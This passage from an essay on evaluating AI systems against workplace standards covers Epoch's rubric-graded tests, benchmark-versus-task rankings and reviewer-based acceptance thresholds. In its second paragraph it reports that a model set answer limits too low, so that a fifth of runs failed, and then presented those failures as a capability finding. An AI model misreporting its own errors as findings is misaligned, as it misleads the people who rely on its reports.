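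Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own work. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Epoch would be willing to hand over a task at 100 percent. Hong and colleagues call 65 percent a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

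Scoring a model by the percentage of items it satisfies can overstate the quality of its work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A mistake like this can make a report worthless even if the report has a clear question, tidy code and a good chart.

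Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on that index but far behind it on Epoch's own tasks.

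| Criterion | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmark index | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Average score against the employee standard | 82% | 65% |
| Tasks on which it met the full standard | None | None |

The index gives no reason to prefer either model. Someone who wanted help with Epoch's kind of work would choose Fable 5.2, though neither model would suit someone who wanted to replace an employee. The index and the tasks also ranked models differently in October, when GPT-6 Astra was above Fable 5.1 on the index but tied with it on the tasks. The 17-point gap is imprecise, because a single task can shift an average over 11 tasks by up to nine points, but it is large enough to show that a general ranking is a poor substitute for a test at the workplace in question.

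The employee standard is appropriate when nobody will check the result, as with Berry's stop-sign detector in a car. The collector had an easier standard to meet because people vet its output, and the same is true of a model that writes drafts. Suppose an analyst needs six hours to write a report, or one hour to check a model's draft and three to repair it. The draft fails the employee standard but still saves two hours. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves, which are the figures this comparison requires.

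The verdict can also depend on whom the model would replace. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee. In October, Epoch had already removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That reliability is enough for charts, because anyone can look at a bad one and ask for another, but it would not be enough for a calculation that nobody repeats.

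### Whether measure and criterion stay apart

These cases support the view that Berry's three parts also apply to tasks with many acceptable answers. FrontierCode and Epoch both have measures, and Epoch also has an acceptable value, with a reason based on use. METR's baseline is a humanly achievable value. Only recall and precision are missing, and Berry never required those two measures in particular.

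A critic can object that these tasks lose something more important, the separation between the measure and the criterion. With stop signs, two people who disagree about whether 95 percent recall is enough can still agree that the recall is 95 percent. A maintainer who decides whether a change is good enough to merge measures it and applies a threshold in the same judgment. If the only requirement in the specification is that the maintainer accept the change, a supplier cannot tell before delivery whether the change meets the specification, because that is not settled until the maintainer decides.

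The stop-sign test also relied on people's judgement, since people made the gold set. But they judged each image once, before the detector existed, and every later detector is tested against the same labels. A reviewer has to judge each new piece of writing after the system produces it, which takes more work and lets the reviewer's opinion of the system influence the result. People also agree about nearly all stop signs, while METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged.

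A specification can still set a threshold for acceptance, such as requiring reviewers to accept at least 60 percent of 200 changes, and anyone can count whether they did. But a lenient reviewer might accept 70 percent of the changes and a strict one only 50, so whether the system passed would depend on who reviewed it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by mixing in human work, as METR did, and requiring reviewers to accept the system's changes at least as often as the human ones. A strict reviewer then lowers both acceptance rates. This works if reviewers cannot tell which changes are human and if the human contributors are the people the system would replace.

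Rubrics go further, because they settle part of the judgement before the system has written anything. How much they can settle depends on the quality being judged. The condition about LOG_WARNING turned a maintainer's preference into a rule that others can apply. Epoch's graders found one of Fable 5.1's charts too cluttered, and it is hard to see what rule could replace that verdict. A limit on the number of labels would also forbid some good charts. For qualities like this, a specification can set who judges, how many pieces of work they see and how often they must be satisfied, but not which charts will satisfy them.

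A supplier would like to see the rubric before signing a contract, but showing it every item carries the same risk as showing it a detector's test images. The customer could disclose the kinds of condition, the rule for combining them and a few graded examples, but keep the acceptance test's tasks secret. For Anna's adviser, the supplier would then know that answers must mention any deadline the client could lose money by missing, but not which deadlines the test will cover.
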